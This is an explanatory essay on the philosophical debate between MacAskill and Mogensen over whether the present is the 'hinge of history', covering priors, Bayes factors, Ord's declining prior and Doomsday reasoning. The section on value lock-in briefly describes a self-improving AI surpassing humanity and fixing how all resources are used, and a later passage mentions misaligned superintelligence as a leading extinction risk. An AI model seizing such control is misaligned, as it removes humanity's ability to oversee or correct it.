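# Mogensen's reply to MacAskill on the hinge of history hypothesis

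## What is the hinge of history hypothesis, and why does MacAskill think it improbable?

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that the present is a uniquely important time for how the rest of human history goes. The name comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who seems to have believed it. Many longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most, or very greatly, in judging what to do, also take it seriously. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), argued that the hypothesis is very probably false. Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, replied that MacAskill's arguments fail to show this, though he does not argue that the hypothesis is true.

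MacAskill (2019) published an early version of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He reworked it as a paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020), which became a chapter of *Ethics and Existence*, a 2022 volume on Parfit's legacy. Mogensen (2022) replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, which was released as a working paper in August 2022 and later published in the journal *Analysis* (84(1), 47–55). MacAskill has since moved some way from his old position. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he attributed the change largely to progress in AI.

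### Parfit's claim and two views that support it

Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He explained that science and technology had changed the world faster than ever before and would soon give us still greater powers over our surroundings and our successors. If we act wisely for a few centuries, he argued, humanity will get through its most dangerous period, and our descendants could then spread through the galaxy. He went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, saying that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only we could start a civilisation that fills a galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and we could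 also end it.

MacAskill notes that Parfit asserts all this in his books only in passing, without argument. In the talk, Parfit argues briefly that a large asteroid could wipe out a species that lives on one planet, and that the danger shrinks once people have settled elsewhere. MacAskill therefore looks for worldviews that would make the claim reasonable and finds two.

The time of perils view, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall if humanity survives. Nuclear weapons gave us the means to destroy ourselves, and synthetic biology may soon let people make pathogens that could kill everyone. Proponents expect the risk to fall within a few centuries, because either humanity will become wise enough to manage its technology or it will have spread too widely for one disaster to end it. MacAskill points out that the present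 is special on this view only if several other things are also true. If the risk will be higher still in some later century, that century may matter more. If the risk stays high permanently, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and reducing this century's risk is worth much less. And if nobody can reduce the risk, the fact that it is high is no reason to act.

The value lock-in view holds that a coming technology will let some agents fix the values that govern the future indefinitely. MacAskill associates it mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI. In their version, people build an AI that can improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier, and within days or weeks the system may surpass all of humanity combined. Its goals, or the goals of whoever controls it, then determine how every resource within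 reach is used. The forum post also describes a more general version, which MacAskill credits to Carl Shulman, in which the decisive moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motives and values of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

### Influentialness, and whether to spend or invest

MacAskill defines the vague words "important" and "critical" with a practical question in mind. He asks whether people who want to do good impartially should spend their resources now or invest them so that somebody can do more good later. By investment he means saving money and spending time to increase the number of impartial altruists.

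Longtermists have a reason to invest their money now and spend it later. If civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting two centuries forfeits almost none of the future they hope to improve, and meanwhile the money grows. At a real return of 5% a year, it grows by a factor of about 17,000 in 200 years (1.05²⁰⁰). Much of that growth only keeps pace with a richer world, so MacAskill also gives a relative figure. If the return exceeds the growth rate of the world economy by one percentage point, the investment's share of the economy rises about sevenfold over the same period (1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3). The relative figure is arguably more relevant, since a fortune buys less influence when everyone else is richer too, and a sevenfold rise is still a strong reason to wait, other things being equal.

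Spending now could do more good than spending a much larger sum later if present opportunities are good enough. MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly then. He takes the idea from a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good a philanthropist does at a given time depends on the amount spent, how quickly returns diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities available. Influentialness is the scale factor. MacAskill then applies it to people at particular times, because a poor farmer in the Central African Republic might live at the most influential time in history and have no way to use its opportunities. In the forum post, one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct work only, to a longtermist altruist living at the first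 time than to one living at the second.

This differs considerably from the everyday notion of importance because it depends on the good a person could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who foresaw Hitler's career and had the chance to talk him out of politics would count as highly influential, even if they let the chance pass. Knowledge also matters. In MacAskill's example, a hunter-gatherer had an opportunity to shape the whole human future but no means of knowing it, so they were not influential even though they lived at a pivotal time.

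MacAskill uses our own probabilities to calculate "expected good", even when we are assessing someone who lives centuries from now and knows far more than we do. He explains this with the value of information. Suppose a correct decision about a unit of resources yields 1 unit of value and a wrong one yields nothing. If you have a 60% chance of deciding correctly and some future person has an 80% chance, you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to pass the resources on to them.

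Finally, influentialness does not include returns on investment. Otherwise, earlier generations would always have an advantage simply because their money has longer to compound.

MacAskill's version of the hypothesis states that we are "among the very most influential people ever", and that the total number of people who will ever live is astronomically large. He suggests reading "among the very most influential" as, say, among the top million. This claim is bolder than Parfit's, which concerned the next few centuries and not the people alive today. MacAskill makes it bolder on purpose, because an altruist should save whether the peak of influence is one century away or ten, and only a peak within our own lifetimes supports spending now. He also includes a vast future in the claim, whereas he thinks Parfit would have asserted only that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, then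 we are among the most influential people ever. But Parfit can hardly have thought extinction nearly certain, so by MacAskill's reckoning he would have had to give the unconditional claim a probability above 10%. Mogensen first objects to including the vast future in the hypothesis.

### The prior

How probable is the hypothesis before we look at any evidence about our own time? MacAskill answers with the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, states as a rule for reasoning about one's own place in the world: reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your reference class. Bostrom illustrates it with a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows this and nothing else should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If all the prisoners bet accordingly, ninety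 of them win, whereas if they toss coins about fifty do. Nobody need have assigned the prisoners to their cells at random, since their ignorance is enough. In general, if *m* of *n* observers have some property,

Pr(I have the property) = *m*/*n*.

By the same rule, MacAskill says, the prior probability that he is among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

To apply the rule to influence he needs a figure for the number of people to come. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. At one billion people per century, which he describes as a tenth of current levels, that makes 10¹⁶ people. The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars. If humanity settles 0.1% of them and each supports as many people as the Earth, the total comes to 10⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁴. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is then

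10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸,

which is roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill does not rest his case on the larger figure. With only 10¹⁴ people to come, fewer than the Earth alone might support, the prior is 10⁶ / 10¹⁴ = 10⁻⁸, about the chance of winning a lottery.

These probabilities are conditional on the future population being that large. The forum post did not make this clear at first. It used an expected number of centuries to reach a prior of one in a million for the present century. In March 2020 MacAskill added a correction, saying that if civilisation lasts for *n* centuries, the prior that ours is the most influential is 1/*n*, and that the overall prior depends on how probable each value of *n* is.

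MacAskill's reasoning resembles the Doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in the sequence of humans that the sequence will probably end soon. Some philosophers block that inference with the self-indication assumption, which gives more prior weight to worlds with more observers. MacAskill accepts this assumption but says it does not undermine his own argument. Even if we can be confident that we live in a populous world, we still have to ask how likely we are to be among its most influential inhabitants.

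Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, proposed a different prior in the comments on the forum post. MacAskill calls the proposal a red herring. He agrees that there are reasons to expect earlier people to have more influence, but he wants to treat them as evidence rather than build them into the prior. He dismisses one such reason, that earlier people have more of the future ahead of them, as too small to matter, because the first person has only about twice as many lives ahead as the median person.

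### Why a low prior might stay low

Evidence can make a claim credible even if its prior probability was tiny. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, whatever sequence appears had a prior probability of 1 in 52!, or about 10⁻⁶⁸, yet you should still believe what you see. MacAskill accepts this, but argues that the hinge of history hypothesis is more like a pack that comes out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the diamonds, and so on. Perfect order is as probable as any other single sequence, but it has another possible explanation, which is that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if you had put the chance of that at one in a million, it is now some sixty orders of magnitude more probable than a shuffled pack falling into order. MacAskill calls a conclusion of this sort "fishy".

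In MacAskill's argument, bad reasoning corresponds to the unshuffled pack. People who reason badly about history might quite easily come to believe that they live at its hinge, but very few of the people who ever live could believe it correctly. So if we seem to be among the most influential people ever, the likelier explanation is that our reasoning has gone wrong. In the forum post, MacAskill adds that nobody would be as suspicious of the conclusion that they lived in the 1,047th most influential century.

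MacAskill also suggests biases that might lead us to overrate the importance of our own time. One is salience bias, since present events are vivid to us, while future technologies are unknown and we take past upheavals for granted. His example is Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher who urged his ruler to unify the feudal states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Another is confirmation bias, because people who want the world to take extinction more seriously, among whom MacAskill includes himself and Parfit, would welcome a general belief that the risk is high, whether or not it is. In the forum post, he adds that past alarms about technology have a poor record, with examples including nuclear power, trains and bicycles. These points don't show that the present alarm is mistaken, and MacAskill says in the post that he dislikes dismissing an argument outright by pointing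 to biases. He uses them to urge caution in moving away from the prior.

How far would the evidence have to move us? The usual measure is the Bayes factor, the number of times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, in *Redefine Statistical Significance*, a paper that MacAskill draws on, give the rule for using it:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

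A prior of 10⁻⁸ means odds of about 1 to 100 million, and a posterior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Getting from one to the other takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. (A footnote in his chapter mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, which is the posterior odds, but his arithmetic follows the standard definition.) Statisticians sometimes call a factor of 100 decisive. A randomised trial that only just reaches the conventional threshold of significance, a p-value of 0.05, gives a factor of about 3; Benjamin and colleagues put the range at 2.5 to 3.4. The case for a time of perils or for value lock-in consists of informal arguments about events that have not happened, and few outside critics had examined those arguments closely when MacAskill wrote. He sees no reason to give these arguments much more weight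 than one such trial, let alone three million times as much.

The "three million times" figure slightly exaggerates the gap. Bayes factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so about fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 would be enough (3¹⁵ is roughly 14 million). That requirement is less extreme, but still hard to meet with arguments whose authors have read and influenced one another.

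The forum post reaches the same result by another route, which may be more persuasive. If people at the true hinge of history would certainly see signs of it, the strength of our evidence depends on how often people at other times would see equally impressive signs. MacAskill mentions the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars. If at least one century in a hundred produces such false signs, seeing them ourselves raises the odds that we live at the hinge by a factor of at most 100. A factor of 100 would lift the post's prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and the chapter's prior of 10⁻⁸ to about one in a million.

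One objection is that it makes no practical difference whether ours is the most influential time, as long as it is enormously influential. MacAskill replies that if a still more influential time is coming, altruists should try to send their resources to it. A better objection, which he credits to Greg Lewis, is that only the times we can actually send resources to matter for the decision, perhaps the next thousand years. MacAskill largely concedes this and considers a restricted hypothesis, on which we are among the most influential of the people who will live in that period. This compares us with billions or hundreds of billions of people, so the prior is far less extreme. He still thinks it improbable that the peak of influence falls on us and not on someone else in the same thousand years.

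### The evidence he grants

MacAskill accepts that our time looks unusual. Humanity now occupies one world, whereas nearly everyone in a future interstellar civilisation would live when it occupied many. Being on one world may make extinction easier. It also makes any given sum a larger share of all the resources there are, and lets one person reach almost anyone else almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years. MacAskill says that this should cause a major update towards the hypothesis.

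He then qualifies this argument. The yearly chance of a large asteroid strike is about one in a hundred million, and humanity would probably survive one. Ord puts total existential risk this century at about one in six and attributes almost two-thirds of that to misaligned superintelligence. A second planet would do little to stop such a superintelligence. The single-planet period could last for tens of thousands of years. Even a civilisation spread across the solar system would stay closely connected, because light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour.

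MacAskill considers the pace of economic growth the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. The world economy grows by around 3.5% a year, which it cannot do indefinitely. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. We therefore live in a rare period of fast growth, and a period that works through possible inventions quickly is more likely to reach the decisive ones. MacAskill says that if you think it even 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, you should think it at least 10% likely that it falls within the 10,000-year period we live in.

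This is a large concession. If the 10% is spread evenly over a hundred centuries, the present one gets 1 in 1,000. That figure is for a century rather than a million people, so it isn't directly comparable with 10⁻⁸, but it suggests that the astronomical numbers matter less once MacAskill accepts this evidence. The remaining question is why influence should peak now rather than in some other century of the next few millennia. MacAskill says that neither living on a single planet nor the growth rate helps much to answer this, because both will probably still distinguish people born a century or two from now. Fast growth may even be evidence against our being the most influential, since long-term plans are harder to make when technology keeps changing the conditions they depend on. He concludes that influence could easily peak at some point in the coming few millennia, but he thinks it unlikely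 that the people who will have the most of it are alive today. He also expects them to come later because influence appears to have risen through history as knowledge has grown.

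## Does Mogensen defeat the argument from a low prior?

Mogensen first objects that MacAskill argues against a hypothesis Parfit did not hold. Parfit thought we live at the hinge of history because our survival is in doubt. MacAskill's wording includes the claim that an astronomical number of people will live, which can be true only if humanity survives. If we learned that MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity was not about to die out, so preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. On Parfit's conception, preventing extinction is urgent because we live at the hinge.

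Mogensen suggests repairing the hypothesis by having it claim that the *expected* size of the future population is astronomical, rather than the actual size. The expected size is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Somebody who thinks we may well go extinct soon can accept this claim, because even a modest chance of a vast future makes the average vast. But MacAskill's calculation of the prior doesn't work for the revised hypothesis.

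### The prior when the future is uncertain

Let *N* be the number of people living now or later, counted in millions, and let F be the property of being among the million most influential of them. If we knew that *N* was some number *n*, the self-sampling assumption would give Pr(F | *N* = *n*) = 1/*n*. Since we don't know *N*, we have to average over its possible values:

Pr(F) = Σ Pr(F | *N* = *n*) Pr(*N* = *n*) = Σ (1/*n*) Pr(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*).

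Mogensen points out that it is a mistake to work out the expected population first and then take its reciprocal, 1/E(*N*), and that MacAskill's forum post arguably makes this mistake. The result can differ greatly from E(1/*N*), because the largest possible populations dominate the average of *N*, while the smallest dominate the average of 1/*N*.

In Mogensen's example there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. To complete the example, give the other 90% to MacAskill's future of 10²⁴ people. Counted in millions, the two populations are 7,700 and 10¹⁸, so

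E(1/*N*) = 0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵,

1/E(*N*) = 1/(0.1 × 7,700 + 0.9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The correct prior is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the mistaken one, but it is still only 1 in 77,000. Raising it to 10% would take a Bayes factor of about 8,600. Nearly all of the correct prior comes from the branch in which humanity ends, and the branch with a long future contributes less than 10⁻¹⁸. The correction therefore raises the probability of being among the most influential people mainly by allowing for a future with fewer people.

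The choice of a million people also matters here. MacAskill says that it isn't too significant, and that is true for his own wording. If we raise the threshold from a million people to 7.7 billion, his prior goes from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 10⁻¹⁴, which is still tiny. On the repaired wording, the same change raises the prior from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10, because if ours is the last generation, everybody alive is among the 7.7 billion most influential people living now or later. For a claim about our time, rather than about a few individuals in it, 1 in 10 seems the more natural figure, though a generation that comes first only because nobody follows it is a hinge of history in a rather weak sense.

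MacAskill might be able to strengthen his case by counting past people as well. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people ever is at most 1 in 100,000, however short the future. People who believe the hinge of history hypothesis do usually compare the present with the past. Ord, for instance, stresses that nuclear weapons made human-caused risks to our survival greater than natural ones for the first time.

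Mogensen gives two reasons why comparing us with past people doesn't help. First, anyone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to know how their influence compares with that of people who could receive the money later, and past people matter only as evidence about that. Second, MacAskill believes that the present is more influential than any earlier time, and his second argument depends on this, so he can hardly treat past people as serious candidates for being the most influential. Both reasons seem right. Even without them, adding 100 billion past people to both branches of the example lowers the prior only to about one in a million, which is still about twelve orders of magnitude above 10⁻¹⁸.

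### Do only long futures matter?

As Mogensen acknowledges, William Kiely made a similar point in 2019 in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Kiely reasoned about centuries rather than people, and considered only this century and later ones. The most influential of these must come before humanity goes extinct, so the prior that it is this century cannot be lower than the chance of extinction this century. To get the full prior, Kiely added half the chance that humanity ends next century, a third of the chance that it ends in the century after that, and so on.

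One of Kiely's examples has a 10% chance of extinction this century and otherwise exactly 1,000 centuries of civilisation. The prior is then 0.1 + 0.9/1,000, or 10.09%. MacAskill's original method would take the average length, about 900 centuries, and give 0.11%, or 1.1% after his adjustment for the greater importance of early centuries. Both figures are lower than the 10% chance that this century is the only one left. In another example, with a steady 1% risk per century over at most 1,000 centuries, Kiely gets 4.65%. Kiely also noticed that MacAskill's probabilities sum to more than 1. MacAskill had allowed for as many as 10 billion centuries, and if each has a one in a million chance of being the most influential, the total is 10,000.

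MacAskill replied, "I think I messed up this bit", and accepted that he should have averaged differently, but he kept his conclusion. He argued that being the most influential person matters much less in a small population than in a vast one, so longtermists should focus on futures with vast populations, where the prior is as low as before.

Kiely answered that short futures can matter just as much. Suppose humanity soon faces a challenge, such as handing control to a benevolent AI, and will flourish for billions of years if it succeeds and die out if it fails. If it fails, the total population will be small, but the people who failed could have made it large. This seems right, and it fits MacAskill's own definition, which counts the good a person could do. That definition gives him a reason to set aside short futures only when nobody could have prevented extinction.

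MacAskill's better defence is to apply his argument to the conditional claim he attributes to Parfit, that we are among the most influential people ever *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries. This largely answers the charge of mismatch. Someone can be sure of the conditional while doubting that we will survive, so preventing extinction remains urgent. The self-sampling assumption still applies, and gives the claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ in a world of 10²⁴ people, however likely that world is.

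Mogensen's working paper does not discuss the conditional reading, which weakens its objection. Anyone who holds the time of perils view seems committed to the conditional, since they think that if we survive this period, much less will depend on later generations. Mogensen shows that MacAskill cannot assign a prior of 10⁻¹⁸ to the hypothesis that the present is the hinge if that hypothesis leaves our survival open. But he does not show that the prior is wrong for the claim that, if we survive, we will turn out to have lived at the hinge. Defending that claim requires either evidence strong enough to overcome the prior or a reason to start from a different one.

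### Ord's declining prior

Ord proposed his rival prior in the same comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. MacAskill's prior is uniform, so within a future of any given length, the ten-millionth century is as likely as this one to be the most influential. Ord thinks the prior should decline with time when we don't know when the future will end. This applies especially to extinction and permanent lock-in, because if either happens early, it cannot happen again later.

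His model is Laplace's law of succession, which assumes that a decisive event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the outset. After *n* periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Ord prefers a variant, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 1 and yields 1/(2*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability that the event happens in this one is roughly 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 4,000 with the Jeffreys prior. But Ord would count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century counts as roughly a twentieth of human history, and the probability rises to 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior. Fairly ordinary evidence could then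 raise it above 10%.

MacAskill objected that Ord had changed the question. Ord's prior concerns whether a lock-in or an extinction happens this century, while MacAskill wants to know whether we are the most influential people, which somebody must be. If you apply Laplace's rule to being the strongest person ever, the first human should be 50% confident of being the strongest, even while expecting billions of successors. If there will be exactly three people, their chances add up to only 3/4, although one of them must be the strongest. The rule's results also depend on whether you start counting at the origin of our species, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. You could also apply the rule separately to a lock-in of Kantian values, of fascist values and so on, until some lock-in this century became almost certain.

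Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the length of the future is radically unknown or where an early event rules out later ones, not for superlatives in general. That deals with the objection about the strongest person, and it makes the missing quarter less troubling, because a lock-in might never happen. The starting date matters less if we count lives, since early populations were small. For the multiplying hypotheses, he suggested giving each kind of event its own prior. He also argued that a tiny prior for the hinge is itself fishy. If humanity goes extinct or locks in its values next century, it would hardly be surprising for that century to be the most influential, so the tiny prior implies that neither will happen. It is odd to learn this just from counting the people who might live in the distant future.

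Ord's prior has a serious problem. When asked, Ord acknowledged that it gives a "quite high" probability that the most influential century is already past. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event is 1 in 2,001, which he said "reflects poorly on the prior", though he didn't quite rule the prior out. MacAskill suggested that so many uneventful centuries should move us towards models with a very low chance of the event per century, and Ord agreed that this could reduce or even remove the advantage of mixing his prior with MacAskill's.

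The problem is milder on the version Ord prefers. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of 2,000 uneventful centuries is about 1 in 79. If we count lives instead, dividing history into twenty periods that each contain as many lives as the present population, the chance is about 1 in 8. But the result varies from 1 in 2,001 to 1 in 8 depending on the choice of rule and unit, so it is weak support for an argument, and MacAskill's complaint about arbitrariness has some force. Ord put more weight on the weaker claim that the prior should decline somehow. MacAskill was sympathetic to that but thought Ord's version declined too steeply.

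### How much being early matters

The weaker claim may be all that MacAskill's critics need. Suppose that 10²⁴ people will live, and that the million most influential all fall among the first 10¹¹, which is roughly everyone born so far. For a person who knows nothing about their place in history, the probability of being one of the million is 10⁻¹⁸. For a person who knows that they are among the first 10¹¹, it is

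10⁶ / 10¹¹ = 10⁻⁵.

So knowing that we are early gives a factor of 10¹³. Even if there is only a 10% chance that influence falls so early, the probability is at least 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the original prior. MacAskill doubted that informal arguments could supply the Bayes factor he asked for, but the fact that we were born early supplies a much larger one, given a modest credence that early people matter most. We still need to show that the present matters more than, say, the Roman Empire or the twenty-third century, but that takes much less evidence.

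MacAskill grants a good deal of this. He prefers to count our being early as evidence, but in his reply to Ord he said he would understand if somebody made it part of the prior, and agreed that models on which being early matters would outweigh his own choice. The final probability is the same whether we treat our being early as evidence or as part of the prior, provided we count it once. In a footnote to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he put his credence that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, while calling the figures "very made-up". That is low but not astronomically low, and his dispute with Ord is over a factor of about ten.

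Another commenter saw a problem with relying on our being early. If 10²⁴ people will live, the chance of finding oneself among the first 10¹¹ is only 10⁻¹³. We may just be very lucky, but it may instead be that the future is short, in which case we are not early, or that early people have less influence than it seems.

### Should a low prior make us expect extinction?

Mogensen examined this difficulty in *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), three years before his reply to MacAskill. Like MacAskill, he starts from the thought that you are very unlikely, before considering any evidence, to be among the most important people who will ever live. By importance he means, roughly, the largest expected difference that any action open to you could make to the value of human history. It does not matter whether you take the action or whether it succeeds.

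He supposes that either 100 billion people will ever live, because humanity dies out during the time of perils, or 100 trillion will. In both cases, 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and only they are as important as we seem to be. They make up a tenth of everyone if humanity dies out and a ten-thousandth if it survives, so finding that you are one of them is 1,000 times more likely if humanity dies out. If you began 5% confident in extinction, your odds on survival were 19 to 1. They now fall to 0.019 to 1, so you should be about 98% confident that humanity will die out.

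In the worked example above, learning that you were among the million most influential people living now or later would also lower the probability of the long future, from 90% to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. On this reasoning, a low prior combined with a firm belief in our own importance shows that we are almost certainly doomed, not that the hinge of history hypothesis is false.

The self-indication assumption is a well-known answer to the original Doomsday argument, which reasons from birth rank. In Mogensen's example, the extra weight it gives to populous worlds multiplies the odds on survival by 1,000, which exactly cancels the shift towards extinction. One reason to distrust the assumption is Bostrom's story of a philosopher who tells physicists they needn't run an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe, because one implies a trillion times as many observers and is therefore almost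 certainly true.

Mogensen argues that the self-indication assumption does not block his version of the Doomsday argument. You know, in the barest sense, "I am here now", and you know that exactly one person occupies this place and time whichever hypothesis is true. A random observer is 1,000 times less likely to be that person in the larger population, so this knowledge already cancels the extra weight that the assumption gives to the larger population. It also implies that you were born before anybody who exists only if humanity survives, so your exact birth rank is no further evidence about the total, and the original Doomsday argument fails. But it does not imply that you are important, so Mogensen concludes that your importance is further evidence for extinction, which the extra weight can no longer offset.

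This last step looks mistaken. In his example, the 10 billion important people are all among the first 100 billion. A tenth of the people born that early are therefore important whether or not humanity survives, so someone who already knows they were born early learns nothing about the total number of people from finding out that they are important. A fact that is equally likely on both hypotheses, given what you already know, is not evidence for either, even if what you know does not imply it. If the step is mistaken for this reason, the self-indication assumption answers both versions of the argument, and the odds stay at 19 to 1.

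The same assumption gives MacAskill, who accepts it, a reply to the reply of 2022. If we weight each possible population by its size, the prior becomes

Σ (1/*n*) × *n* Pr(*N* = *n*)/E(*N*) = 1/E(*N*),

which is the formula that Mogensen called a mistake. It is a mistake only for those who use the self-sampling assumption alone. MacAskill could therefore keep a prior of about 10⁻¹⁸ even on the repaired wording, but it would do him little good. Once we take into account that we are alive now, the extra weight on large populations cancels, the 10% chance of a short future returns, and the probability goes back up to at least 1 in 77,000.

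People who reject the self-indication assumption need another way to escape Mogensen's argument. Supposing that the risk of extinction never falls doesn't help, because at 15% per century humanity would probably be extinct within 450 years and almost certainly within 3,000. Mogensen finds it more promising to doubt that we can do much about the risk. Our time may be as dangerous as Parfit thought, yet nothing you or I do may change the odds. We would then not be especially important, and our position would not be evidence that humanity's future is short. In 2019 Mogensen said he leaned towards this view, which agrees with MacAskill's that people alive today have less influence over the far future than they appear to have. He was unsure whether work to prevent extinction would still rank highly if it were true.

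## Does rising influence in the past show that later people will have more?

MacAskill's second argument is meant to work whatever our priors are. It has two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

1. The influence of comparable people has increased over time, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown.
2. We should expect knowledge and opportunities to go on growing.
3. So we should expect the later people to whom we can pass resources to be more influential than we are.

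His main comparison is with a well-educated European in 1600. He would rather that person passed their resources on to us than tried to do good with them directly, for three reasons. First, opportunities to do good were worse, because people in 1600 did not know about most of the existential risks they faced, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and could have done nothing about them anyway. Second, they knew much less science. Educated people believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, and they had no idea how long the future might be. The third and, in his view, most important reason is moral progress. People in 1600 celebrated torture and thought slavery and steep inequality were natural, so even a well-meaning person would have had very different priorities from ours.

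MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear, because people could already have foreseen some of the dangers of new technology. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the success of deep learning, which gave AI safety researchers a better idea of what to work on, came later. Population ethics, which bears on how bad extinction would be, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill thinks the trend holds even for helping one's own contemporaries, although a richer world might seem to leave less to do. In 1920 nobody could supply the poorest people with cheap life-saving medicines, and in 1970 donors could not reliably tell which aid would work.

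MacAskill expects the trend to continue because so many questions remain open. We don't know how AI and synthetic biology will develop, whether civilisation would recover from a major catastrophe, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. Parfit himself hoped that non-religious ethics, which he thought was at a very early stage, would make great progress. If it does make such progress, MacAskill argues, our successors will spend resources better than we can. This does not mean altruists should wait forever, since learning will eventually slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to improve.

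But better knowledge helps later people only if something important is still undecided when they get it. On the value lock-in view, influence rises as the decisive technology approaches and then falls almost to nothing. That view and MacAskill's both predict a rise up to the present, so the rise alone does little to decide between them. MacAskill's argument also requires that extinction or lock-in is unlikely to happen before later people gain that knowledge, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

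### Are we the most influential people so far?

Mogensen points out that MacAskill mostly compares earlier people with us, and gives little evidence that those earlier people were more influential than the people before them. The comparisons would give the same results if influence had been flat for centuries and then jumped recently, and a recent jump looks more like a hinge than a steady climb does. Knowledge clearly grew between 1600 and 1920 as well, as MacAskill could reply, but that does not show that opportunities grew with it.

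The argument also implies that we are the most influential people so far, and Mogensen objects that the self-sampling assumption makes this improbable. How improbable it is depends on the exact claim, because the prior of at most 1 in 100,000 was for being among the million most influential people born so far, while this argument is about our time as a whole. If about a twentieth of everyone ever born is alive now, as Ord estimates, the prior probability that the most influential person so far is alive now is about 5%, which ordinary evidence could easily raise. And if influence rises steadily, every generation is the most influential so far, so it is no great coincidence that ours is.

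The objection is stronger as a complaint about uneven standards. MacAskill is willing to believe, on informal historical evidence, that we are more influential than everyone before us, but he wants a Bayes factor of 10 million before he believes that we are at the hinge. He can reply that the second claim compares us with vastly more people.

Mogensen also finds it surprising that influence could rise at all, because causes come before their effects. People in 1600 affected us and we cannot affect them, so it is hard to see how we could have more influence over history than they had. Part of the answer is MacAskill's point that even the first person has only about twice as many lives ahead of them as the median person. In a future of 10²⁴ people, the numbers of lives ahead of someone in 1600 and someone today differ by less than one part in ten trillion.

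That covers the number of people affected, but earlier people also shape what later people want and can do. A footnote to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* quotes C. S. Lewis, who argued in *The Abolition of Man* that every generation has power over its successors, so human power does not simply accumulate. He expected one dominant age to resist its predecessors most successfully and to control everyone after it.

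Mogensen thinks that influence can rise only because MacAskill uses a technical definition, which leaves out returns on investment. If people in 1600 did good mainly by improving the opportunities, abilities and goals of people today, we might count that good as a return on investment and so leave it out of their influence. The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as investment.

### Whose beliefs count?

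The definition also seems to conflict with MacAskill's use of past ignorance. He says that the probabilities in "expected good" are our own. But we know things that people in 1600 did not, and by our probabilities some of the actions open to them would have done enormous good. Mogensen says that their ignorance may have limited only their knowledge of how much good they could do, and not how much they could do in expectation.

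Moral ignorance raises a similar problem. Influentialness depends on how much good a person *can* do, whether or not they do it. Mistaken moral beliefs make people less likely to choose the best option but do not remove that option.

Mogensen accepts a repair for both problems, which he credits to an anonymous referee and Ben Eggleston. We ask what a past person would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good. Their own factual and moral beliefs determine the choice, and our beliefs determine what it was worth. In symbols, the influence of a person *p* is

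E_us[V_us(*a*)], where *a* is the action that maximises E_p[V_p(*a*)].

Here V is the value of an action according to *p*'s moral beliefs or ours, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that *p* or we would give them. Suppose that a rich man in 1600 can pay for either a school or a witch-hunt, which he thinks will prevent storms. We judge the school to be worth 10 units and the witch-hunt −2. His influence is 10 if we define it as the most good he could do. Under the repaired definition, it is −2 if he would choose the witch-hunt when trying to do the most good.

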